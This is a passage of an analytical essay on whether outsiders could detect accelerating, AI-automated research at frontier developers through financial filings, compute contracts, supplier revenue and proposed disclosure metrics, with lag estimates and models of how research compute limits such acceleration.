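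An outsider needs other evidence to estimate how much OpenAI spent on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that research used about half of OpenAI's compute. If it also accounted for about half of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill, it cost around $8 billion, or just under a quarter of the company's total costs. That estimate is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell from it how much of the research compute was used to run AI systems as researchers.

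The leak also lacked the parts of an S-1 that proved most useful in Anthropic's case. Private accounts contain no risk factors, and OpenAI didn't have to publish corrections when its expectations changed. Outsiders saw only the accounts for a year that had already ended, with no later versions to compare them with.

### Measures that would fill the gap

Researchers have proposed several figures that would be more informative than a total for research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, suggests tracking capital's share of research spending. Capital here mostly means compute, and the share is

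capital's share = spending on capital ÷ (spending on capital + spending on staff).

If AI systems take over work from people, a developer should spend a larger share of its research budget on compute and a smaller share on salaries. For Anthropic, the rough estimate of $6.5 billion for research compute, out of $9.7 billion in total research spending, would put compute's share at about two-thirds in the first half of 2026. That calculation depends on the same shaky assumptions as before and counts all other research spending as staff costs.

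Capital's share can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. It rises if chips get more expensive or if researchers decide to train a bigger model. Stock compensation can lower it, because employees' stock costs the company more as its valuation grows. If a developer's research sped up, its stock price might jump and capital's share might fall even as automation increased.

The three-way split of research spending that Chan and colleagues proposed would solve part of this problem, because it separates experiments from AI labor (compute that runs AI systems as researchers). A hypothetical developer might spend $3 billion on staff, $6 billion on experiments and $1 billion on AI labor in one year, then raise AI labor to $4 billion the next year and leave the other amounts unchanged. Capital's share would rise from 70% to 77%, which an outsider might attribute to a larger training run.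 The three-way report would show that spending on AI labor had quadrupled.

Starting with annual accounts for 2027, a new US accounting rule will require listed companies to disclose how much employee pay each main expense line contains, including research and development where a company reports it as a separate line. This will give investors a better figure for staff costs. But a developer that rents its compute can leave the rental cost in the remainder of the line, together with the research department's other purchases, so investors will still have to guess how much it spends on compute.

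Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic published it in September 2026, days after Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company argued that compute is worth tracking because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

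IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, says that safety research used about 6% of the compute Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20. Within the AI-driven part of that work, safety's share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers.

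The 12% compares safety with other research only within the research compute that AI systems used. Neither percentage shows how large that part was, or how Anthropic divided its total compute between research and customers. An outsider trying to detect a research loop would want those two numbers most.

Anthropic's measure of AI's role in research is more helpful. Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Anthropic calls the system a prototype and says that comparisons between developers would need common methods and independent checks.

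Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers report their compute use in something closer to a financial report. A developer would log every job on its chips, with details such as the type of chip, the hours used, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit and use both AI and people to sort the jobs into categories. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle.

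Disclosing the percentage of chips devoted to each use is mainly meant to make it possible to cap research on capabilities, but it would also show how a developer divides its chips between customers and research, which contracts and expense lines leave unclear. If a developer moved a tenth of its chips from customers to research, the change would appear within weeks, even if the developer bought nothing. However, the main research category combines training runs and experiments with the internal use of AI for research. A developer could switch chips from experiments to AI systems that do research without changing the published percentages, so the disclosures would still need the finer split that Chan and colleagues want.

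Dean and Larsen would have developers first report the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and then move them into financial disclosures as soon as possible, because misreporting there carries real liability. They admit that their basic method isn't robust against a company determined to cheat, which could do research on compute outside the audited system or label capabilities work as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

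### Who should see the numbers?

Developers can object that publishing such figures would help their competitors. If a leading developer's report showed a sudden shift of compute from experiments to AI labor, rivals would learn that using AI systems as researchers had become worth the compute. They could then make the same shift without repeating the trial and error behind it, which could speed up the race.

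Anthropic made this argument when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts of metrics for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic used for its determination about the threshold.

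The objection is stronger for a forecast or a description of a training method, which could save a rival months of work, than for a three-way split of research spending, which would reveal much less. Anthropic has already chosen to publish more revealing numbers, including the share of its research that Claude leads and the 250-fold rise in internal use. If those were safe to publish, it is hard to see why the amount spent on AI labor would be too dangerous.

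Developers could report the more sensitive data privately to auditors or governments. Much of the financial system already works this way. A company's auditors read contracts that the public never sees, and SEC staff can review a draft S-1 before the company publishes it, as they did with Anthropic's. Companies may also black out competitively sensitive terms in many of the contracts they file, if those terms aren't material.

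The METR assessment shows that a version of this can work for research. METR saw the confidential evidence and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

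Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact non-public information from the published report. A developer that wanted to hide a research loop could choose not to invite anyone. A government can require reports and punish false ones, but some developers would be more reluctant to tell a government than any other recipient. Private reporting also leaves everyone else dependent on what the recipient chooses to publish. METR's readers know its conclusions but can't see most of the evidence that persuaded it, and METR found that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

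## How quickly does each source show a change?

The disclosure lag is the time from an event inside a company to the first public document that reveals it. When research speeds up, much of this time passes before there is anything to disclose, because managers have to notice the change, decide to raise money or buy compute, and negotiate a deal. The dates of Anthropic's recent deals allow rough estimates of how long the later steps take, but estimates for the earlier steps are mostly guesswork.

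### From the lab to the signature

How quickly managers recognize a faster pace of research depends partly on how often they have a new model to judge it by. Anthropic launched models on June 9 and September 1, 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and published the system card for the next one on November 9, leaving gaps of 12 and 10 weeks. If the pace of research doubled, the next model might improve about twice as much as usual, but one big jump could be luck. Managers who waited for a second big jump would need about five months.

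They could also notice much sooner, since staff use new models before release. They might even predict the change, as Anthropic did when it based its November determination partly on forecasts. But the company has also admitted that it recognized an acceleration only afterward, so a long delay is realistic.

A surge in sales gives some idea of how fast a developer can act once it sees a reason to. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion on February 12, 2026 and had passed $30 billion by April 6. The company announced a deal with Google and Broadcom that day, one with Amazon on April 20 and one with SpaceX on May 6. If the surge prompted these deals, Anthropic decided on and negotiated all three within 12 weeks, though some of the talks may have begun before February and so taken longer.

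Funding rounds can also show a change quickly. Anthropic announced rounds on February 12 and May 28, 15 weeks apart, and Nvidia arranged its investment in SSI within weeks. Companies rarely disclose when they made a decision, so we can only guess how much of the time before a round went to deciding and how much to negotiating.

Signing a funding round takes a day, but some of its money may have been promised earlier. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. An outsider who treated the whole round as new would date nearly a quarter of the money too late. The February round also included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November.

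| Step | Fast | Typical | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | Guess, guided by the gaps between models |
| Decision | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | Guess |
| Negotiation and signing | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 18 weeks | Recent deals, except the slow figure, which is a guess |
| **Total before disclosure** | **6 weeks** | **20 weeks** | **52 weeks** | |
| Disclosure | Same day | 9 weeks | 21 weeks, or never | Anthropic's deals and filings in 2026 |

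### What the law requires, and of whom

A US company that sells shares or notes privately often has to file a notice called Form D with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) dates the first sale to the day the first investor is irrevocably committed, so a company can't postpone the notice by taking the money in installments. The notice gives the amount sold but not the valuation. A company can avoid filing it by relying on a different legal exemption for private sales. The Form D deadline is normally the only one described here that binds a private developer.

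Listed companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, mostly within four business days. These events include material agreements only if they are outside the ordinary course of business. The SEC's investor bulletin *How to Read an 8-K* gives the example of a retail chain, which generally wouldn't have to report a lease for one more store under this requirement. Buying cloud capacity is ordinary business for an AI developer, and selling it is ordinary business for a cloud company, so most of their contracts don't have to be reported under this requirement either.

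Another item on the form covers material financial obligations, including long-term leases. A listed developer might therefore have to report a huge chip lease within days, but could leave a cloud contract of the same size until its next quarterly report.

Listed companies file three quarterly reports a year, on Form 10-Q, and cover the fourth quarter in an annual report. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) says quarterly reports are currently due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company. A newly listed company gets 45 days, whatever its size. Annual reports are due 60 to 90 days after the fiscal year ends.

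If a quarterly report is due 40 days after the quarter ends, a contract signed on the quarter's last day can stay out of the filings for 40 days, and one signed on the first day for about 130. Sometimes the wait is much shorter. Amazon described its April 20 agreement with Anthropic ten days later, in its report for the quarter that had ended in March. But its purchase of shares in Anthropic's May 28 round didn't appear in its quarterly report until July 31, nine weeks later.

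Quarterly reports must also include material changes in risk factors. If a listed developer had published a warning like Anthropic's about accelerating research, it would have to review the wording every quarter, even if its accounts showed nothing unusual.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one semiannual report, so some capital-spending disclosures could come only every half-year. The change was still a proposal on November 24, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). In that article, a group of Wharton professors argues that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

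If the proposed semiannual report had the same 40-day deadline as the quarterly one, a contract signed on January 1 could stay out of the filings until August 9 instead of May 10. According to Fenwick's *SEC proposal would permit optional semiannual reporting on new Form 10-S* (2026), companies would choose once a year and couldn't switch partway through, so a developer couldn't move to semiannual reports in March because of a breakthrough in February. The SEC expects the option to appeal especially to smaller and younger companies, which matters because a developer's orders are easiest to see in the accounts of its smaller suppliers.

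The S-1 has no fixed deadline. A company can submit a confidential draft to the SEC and publish it as late as 15 days before the road show, when it pitches its shares to investors, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. If the road show is postponed, publication can be too. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted its draft on June 1, and it published the S-1 21 weeks later, on October 26. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted a draft too, and warned that going public "may be a while".

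Outsiders predict this date poorly. On September 3, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by October 31 at 88.5%. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, which ruled out a road show before November 10. Once an S-1 is public, though, new information can appear within days, as it did in Anthropic's amendments.

### Announcements, leaks and monthly sales

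A company that wants publicity can announce a deal without waiting for a disclosure deadline. After Anthropic announced its agreement with SpaceX, outsiders waited two weeks to learn the price and five to learn the number of chips. The lag therefore depends on which fact an outsider needs. The announcement showed that Anthropic wanted more compute, but not how much it was willing to pay.

Voluntary disclosure can also stop when a company prepares to go public, because securities law restricts what it can say while selling shares. Anthropic gave a new run-rate figure with each of the three funding rounds before it submitted its draft S-1. AllMind found that the company then published no revenue figure in its newsroom for at least three months. Outsiders lost this regular source of information while the company was preparing the S-1, a much better source.

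Leaks can shorten the wait. On September 29, Reuters reported figures from Anthropic's confidential draft, four weeks before the public filing but 17 weeks after the company first submitted a draft. Reporters often hear about funding rounds while the parties are still negotiating, so news of a round can leak before the deal is signed. But leaks are unpredictable because they depend on someone choosing to talk.

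A supplier may announce a deal promptly without naming the customer, which is the most useful fact. In August 2026, Volta and Bitdeer described a $10 billion data center project in Norway for "an AI Lab" that neither company named. As with Broadcom's $10 billion order, an outsider would learn the project's size well before learning who the customer was.

TSMC publishes each month's revenue around the 10th of the following month, much sooner than its customers publish theirs. The figures are of limited use for detecting new orders, though, because an advanced chip takes several months to make and TSMC records the revenue only when it delivers.

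### How long the hardware takes

Outsiders can learn about a contract before any hardware arrives, but a supplier's sales and a developer's compute costs don't change until delivery. How long delivery takes depends on how the developer gets its compute.

Renting an existing cluster takes weeks or a few months. Anthropic announced its use of Colossus 1 in early May, and its apparent payments to SpaceX in the third quarter exceeded three months of the original fee, so much of the capacity must have been in use by the summer. But a developer can rent a cluster only if someone has one to spare. SpaceX did because its AI business couldn't make use of Colossus 1, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The same article says rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips rose sharply in mid-2026, after years of decline, because demand absorbed every available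 chip. A developer that needs a large cluster during such a shortage might not find one.

New chips take around a year to arrive after they are ordered. By December 2025, Anthropic had placed an $11 billion order with Broadcom for delivery in late 2026. Its April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom covers capacity that starts in 2027, at least nine months after the announcement. These dates fit Anthropic's usual wait of 12 to 18 months. The wait includes time in the supplier's queue, so it could be longer when other developers are also ordering chips.

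Building a data center and filling it with chips takes longer still. Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan with Fluidstack in November 2025. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for the chips by summer 2027, with about 30% still to be paid out some 20 months after the announcement.

Even this project had a head start, because Anthropic and Fluidstack are working with several companies that already control scarce resources such as power connections, permits and equipment. That lets construction go ahead at five sites at once. Starting on an empty field with no grid connection could easily add a year or more, though that figure is a guess. Nvidia expects the first phase of the Ohio site it is backing for OpenAI at least 17 months after the companies agreed on the support.

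### A doubling on January 1

Suppose that the pace of research at an independent US developer doubles on January 1, 2027. The developer rents its compute, and its managers respond by raising money and buying more compute. The fast, typical and slow estimates above give the dates below, ranked by the typical date. Rows about the developer's own filings apply only if it is selling shares to the public or has recently listed them.

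| Source | Earliest | Typical | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk factor in an S-1 during an offering | Late January 2027 | Early April 2027 | Late August 2027 |
| 2. Risk factor in a listed developer's regular report | February or March 2027 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |
| 3. Funding round | Early February 2027, through a leak | Late May 2027 | Mid-January 2028, through Form D |
| 3. Compute contract that someone announces | Early February 2027, through a leak | Late May 2027 | End of December 2027 |
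| 5. Compute contract disclosed only in a supplier's filing | March 2027 | Early August 2027 | End of February 2028 |
| 6. A listed developer's compute costs | Mid-August 2027 | Mid-November 2027 | November 2029 |
| 7. TSMC's monthly revenue | July 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| 8. Chip companies' sales and cloud companies' capital expenditure | Late October 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |

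Risk factors show a change first because managers can revise them without buying anything. The estimates include time for managers to recognize the change and decide that it is material, but no time for negotiation. A private developer does not make such filings, so its funding rounds and contracts are the fastest sources.

The typical date for compute costs assumes that the developer can rent an existing cluster and that outsiders need a full quarter of higher spending to notice. If the developer has to wait for new chips, the change would appear a year or more later. The dates for TSMC and the other chip companies assume that new chips arrive 12 months after the contract in the typical case and 18 months in the slow case. They also assume that TSMC finishes its part about three months before delivery, which is a guess. Some construction spending would begin earlier, but it would be hard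 to distinguish from spending on other customers.

The earliest and latest dates mark a plausible range, and a signal can fall outside it. A private developer can finance an expansion through other companies and never announce a round, and Google or Microsoft can sign a contract without naming the customer. A signal can also come early, since managers who expected the doubling in November could sign a contract in December, before the research had sped up.

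Recognition takes ten of the 20 weeks before a typical signature, and it is the step with the weakest evidence. If it took four weeks, a funding round would become public in mid-April rather than late May. Better measurement inside the lab would reduce the delay more than shorter filing deadlines would.

### How much acceleration would pass first?

A five-month delay matters little if research speeds up over a decade, but Chan and colleagues consider a much faster process. Under their central estimates of the returns to research, and assuming no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of AI systems taking over all AI research and development.

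Their figures imply a simple approximation for the pace *t* months after full automation, relative to where it started:

pace = 19 ÷ (19 − *t*).

The pace is about 1.5 times its starting level after six months, 2.7 times after 12 months, and about ten times after 17 months. Most of the increase comes near the end, so a delay of a few months matters much more late in the process than early on.

We can combine this with the example by assuming either that full automation begins on January 1 or that the pace has already doubled by then, as in the example. The next table shows the pace when each source typically reports and the share of the rise from one to ten that has already happened.

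| Source, at its typical date | If full automation begins on January 1 | If the pace has already doubled by January 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor in an S-1 | 1.2 times (2%) | 2.9 times (21%) |
| Risk factor in a regular report | 1.3 times (3%) | 3.8 times (31%) |
| Funding round or announced contract | 1.3 times (4%) | 3.9 times (32%) |
| Supplier's filing | 1.6 times (7%) | About 8 times (about 80%) |
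| Developer's compute costs | 2.2 times (14%) | Past tenfold |
| TSMC's monthly revenue | 4 times (34%) | Past tenfold |
| Chip sales and cloud capital expenditure | Past tenfold | Past tenfold |

The middle column is reassuring only if managers start reacting as soon as full automation begins. On these figures, the pace would be only about 14% higher after ten weeks, which managers could easily miss, and it wouldn't double until mid-October.

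The right-hand column measures each delay from when managers have something substantial to notice. From that point, the pace would take only about seven and a half months to rise from double to tenfold, in mid-August. With typical delays, outsiders would see the risk factors, funding rounds and announced contracts in time, and a supplier's filing with only a week or two to spare. With the slow estimates, every source would show the change too late.

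These comparisons keep the human delays fixed while research accelerates. Managers might recognize a fivefold pace sooner than a twofold one, and AI systems could help them negotiate, but neither would change the SEC's deadlines or the time it takes to make a chip. If diminishing returns or a compute shortage slowed the research loop, outsiders would have more time to notice it. But if the central figures held, chips ordered on the day a developer's research pace doubled would arrive 12 to 18 months later, at least four months after the pace passed tenfold.

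## Would a research loop on fixed hardware change what a developer buys?

A developer might not order chips for a fast research loop if chips ordered at its start would arrive after most of the acceleration. Whether it orders them depends on how soon research runs short of chips and whether managers wait for a shortage before buying.

### A fixed stock of chips

A developer with a fixed number of chips might divide them between serving customers, running experiments, and running AI systems that work as researchers. The AI researchers think of ideas, write code and interpret results, and the experiments show which ideas work. Good ideas raise software efficiency, meaning the amount of useful AI work that each chip can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

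A developer could run a very large number of AI researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and that a researcher's day of work is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more compute than today's systems, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even 1% of that capacity would run 200,000, compared with the few thousand human researchers a leading developer employs. A developer would therefore probably run short of chips for experiments long before it ran short of chips for AI researchers.

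### Returns to research effort

Software improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast this happens compared with how fast the AI workforce grows. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If *r* is 1, the larger workforce just offsets the harder problems, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 and more time if it is below 1, in which case progress continues but slows.

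Chan and colleagues use this equation for the pace of progress:

pace = constant × (research labor)^λ ÷ (software efficiency)^β.

λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly new gains become harder to find, and *r* is λ ÷ β. Training efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation also took 4.5 months, the fifth would take 1.5 months with the average estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4). The fifth would take 4.5 months if *r* were 1, and nearly eight months if λ were 0.8 and β were 1 (*r* = 0.8).

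The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. These values favor acceleration, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and one goes as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labor by counting people who had published in each field, which is a crude substitute for measuring the work done inside a lab.

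The historical data may also overstate *r* for a developer with fixed hardware, because compute was growing quickly in those years and some software improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. The 2025 software would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new software looks 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, it might have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

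On fixed chips, only the smaller gain counts. In this example, counting only that gain lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would bring an *r* of 1.4 down to about 1.1. Davidson thinks the real correction is smaller because he guesses that AI companies compare new software with old every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow between a discovery and its measurement. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

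### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The equation for *r* leaves out experiments. A loop can increase the number of researchers, but if each idea still needs a test on the same chips, many of those researchers may have to wait.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with another. If σ is above 1, research labor and compute are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer experiments by designing and choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon add little without extra experiments. If σ is zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs a driver for every bus.

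Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating if σ and *r* are both above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

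They estimated σ in two ways, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each lab's compute per employee changed as wages and the price of compute changed.

| How the calculation treats compute | Estimated σ | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute in general | 2.58 | 0.34 | Strong substitutes |
| Number of experiments possible near the scale of the largest training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 | Strong complements |

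A negative σ is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is close enough to zero to be the result of chance.

The two methods disagree because a unit of compute became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, labs used far more of it per employee, which is what they would do if compute could replace labor. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if labor couldn't replace them.

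More efficient software doesn't change the second result. Suppose a lab's research compute is a third of what it uses for its largest training run, enough for a third of a full-scale test. If efficiency doubles, the research chips do twice as much, but the training run that the test has to imitate does too. The lab still has enough compute for only a third of a full-scale test. It would gain if researchers got better at predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones, since the same chips could then run more useful tests. Chan and colleagues note that people already make such predictions from very small experiments and that further research could improve them.

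Neither estimate is strong enough to rely on. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on how headcount changed. The first estimate has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

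### What 36 innovations needed

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers have used to make discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. All of them went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models these were based on. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original experiments used and the capacity of the hardware they ran on.

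Many of the innovations took surprisingly little compute. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, trained their models on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Some of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without a long training run, although the check might need a lot of chips for a short time. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019.

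However, the requirements have been growing. If we exclude innovations that needed almost no operations, the number of operations required rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity required rose about twofold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so a large developer could run many such projects at once.

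How these requirements would change during a research loop depends on why they have grown. If later improvements inherently take more compute to find, a loop running at ten times the normal pace would multiply the compute needed per discovery by 2.5 every five weeks, and a fixed stock of chips would soon slow it down. If researchers used more compute simply because they had more, the requirements might level off once the number of chips did. Barnett found that projects with more hardware performed more operations, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

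He also counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and discoveries that companies kept secret. Labs therefore used more compute than he counted, possibly a lot more. But a lab short of chips could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The study is decent evidence that a loop could find many improvements without new hardware, but not that it could keep doing so for years.

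### When does the loop need more chips?

We can combine these pieces to estimate when a developer would want more hardware. Suppose AI systems do all the research labor, and the developer starts with its research chips split equally between experiments and AI researchers. As its software improves, it divides the same chips in whatever way produces the most research. For each chip running experiments, the number running AI researchers then changes in proportion to

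(software efficiency)^(σ − 1).

If σ is below 1, the developer moves chips toward experiments, because it already has more researchers than it can use. If σ is above 1, it moves chips toward AI researchers, because each chip running them has become so productive. The next table shows the result after software efficiency has risen tenfold, using the average estimates of λ and β from Chan and colleagues.

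| After a tenfold rise in efficiency | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research chips running AI researchers | 9% | 50% | 97% |
| Combined research effort, relative to the start | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6.6 times |
| Pace of progress, relative to the start | 0.2 times | 0.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Research chips needed to keep the original pace, relative to the start | 2.9 times | 1.7 times | 0.8 times |

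If σ is zero, research effort can at most double, however good the software gets, because at that point nearly every research chip is running experiments. New gains keep getting harder to find, so the pace falls. After efficiency has doubled once, which takes about 4.5 months at today's pace, the developer needs about 24% more research chips to avoid slowing down, so it has good reason to buy or rent them at once.

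If σ is 2.58, the pace dips by less than a tenth at first, while experiments still occupy much of the hardware, and then rises above where it started. In that case the developer doesn't need new chips to keep the loop going. It can buy them later, once the gains have given it a better product to sell or a stronger case to make to investors.

These numbers are rough. The estimate of λ comes from years when researchers and compute grew together, so it probably includes some of the benefit of extra compute. A different starting split would also change the results. But regardless of these details, the developer needs more chips sooner when experiments are harder to replace.

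Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed an intermediate model in which σ is 1 and software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective research labor and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by only 46%. To double the pace, the developer would have to double its research compute too, or increase labor about 3.5-fold. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) also guessed that doubling overall progress would require making researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's model to argue that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. If so, demand for chips would rise as the loop made researchers more productive, well before research stalled.

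More chips wouldn't help a developer much if something else were the bottleneck. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat human labor, experiments, running AI systems and training new models as separate possible bottlenecks. If AI can do most research tasks but people still have to do the rest, each additional AI researcher contributes less. A developer in that position might hire people or wait for a more capable model.

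What a developer buys also depends on the kind of software progress it makes. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology increases the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute and shrinks the set of tasks that only people can do. A more efficient model frees chips, but a more capable one might use them up if it takes over new tasks and needs far more compute to run. The paper leaves to future research how a developer would divide its compute among all its uses, so estimates of when it would buy more chips are still mostly rough calculations.

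### Moving chips before buying them

Whatever σ is, a developer can move chips from serving customers to research before it orders more. According to a summary of Invest Like the Best's podcast interview *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer described moving compute freely among developing models, speeding up the company's own work and serving customers.

How much research compute a developer can gain this way depends on how it was already dividing its chips. By a rough estimate, Anthropic used 2.7 times as much compute for research as for customers in the first half of 2026, so moving half of its serving chips to research would increase its research compute by about 19%. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, so the same move would have increased its research compute by 50%. Even in the worst case, with σ at zero, that move would have given OpenAI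 more than the 24% increase required for a first doubling of efficiency, and Anthropic close to it. Neither could have reached the 190% increase required for a tenfold rise in efficiency, even by moving all of its serving chips to research.

Better software also lets a developer serve the same customers with fewer chips. If serving became twice as efficient and demand stayed the same, half of the serving chips would be free for research without any loss of sales. But customers would probably want more. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a developer that gives freed chips to its researchers usually gives up revenue.

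The loss might be worth accepting for a few months, but less so for years, especially for a company with fixed payments on its chips and data centers. If a developer moved half of its serving chips to research and revenue fell by half, it would be short of money just when it wanted to buy more compute. Moving chips is therefore most useful in a short loop, or while the developer waits for new hardware.

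### What is tripling the chips worth?

A developer deciding whether to order chips can compare the benefit with what its software will gain anyway. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimated that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. Tripling the chips for a training run would have about the same direct effect on the model as this many months of software progress:

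12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 6 = 7.4 months.

If software progress becomes twice as fast, tripling the number of chips is worth only 3.7 months of that progress, or about three weeks if it becomes ten times as fast.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. An older estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, and tracks the most efficient models to reach each level of capability, including levels that other models had already reached. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, so the higher figures may not apply to a leading developer.

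| Yearly gain in efficiency | Tripling the chips equals | If the pace doubles | If the pace rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 6 times | 7.4 months | 3.7 months | 3 weeks |
| 16 times | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 2 weeks |
| 60 times | 3.2 months | 1.6 months | 10 days |

New chips usually take 12 to 18 months to arrive. While a developer waits 12 months for its order, its software improves about sixfold at the current rate, or 36-fold at twice that rate. The chips then provide a further threefold gain. During a fast research loop, a manager could reasonably decide that a big order was a slow and expensive way to gain a few months of progress.

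But this comparison understates the value of chips, because it counts only their effect on a single training run. The developer could also use them for experiments, which would speed up the search for better software. In Greenblatt's model, tripling research compute raises the pace of software progress by about 64%. Over the first year, software would become about 19 times as efficient instead of six times. The extra experiments would therefore add a gain of a little over three times, as much as the chips' direct effect.

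Software efficiency can't fully replace experiments, either. The yearly gain measures how much less compute it takes to reach a capability that some model already has. A lab that wants to know whether an idea works in its next and largest model still has to test it at close to that scale. Epoch AI warns that much of the measured progress may come from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Someone testing such a change on a small cluster might see almost no benefit and drop it. Epoch AI also warns that the estimates of progress could be wrong by close to a factor of ten.

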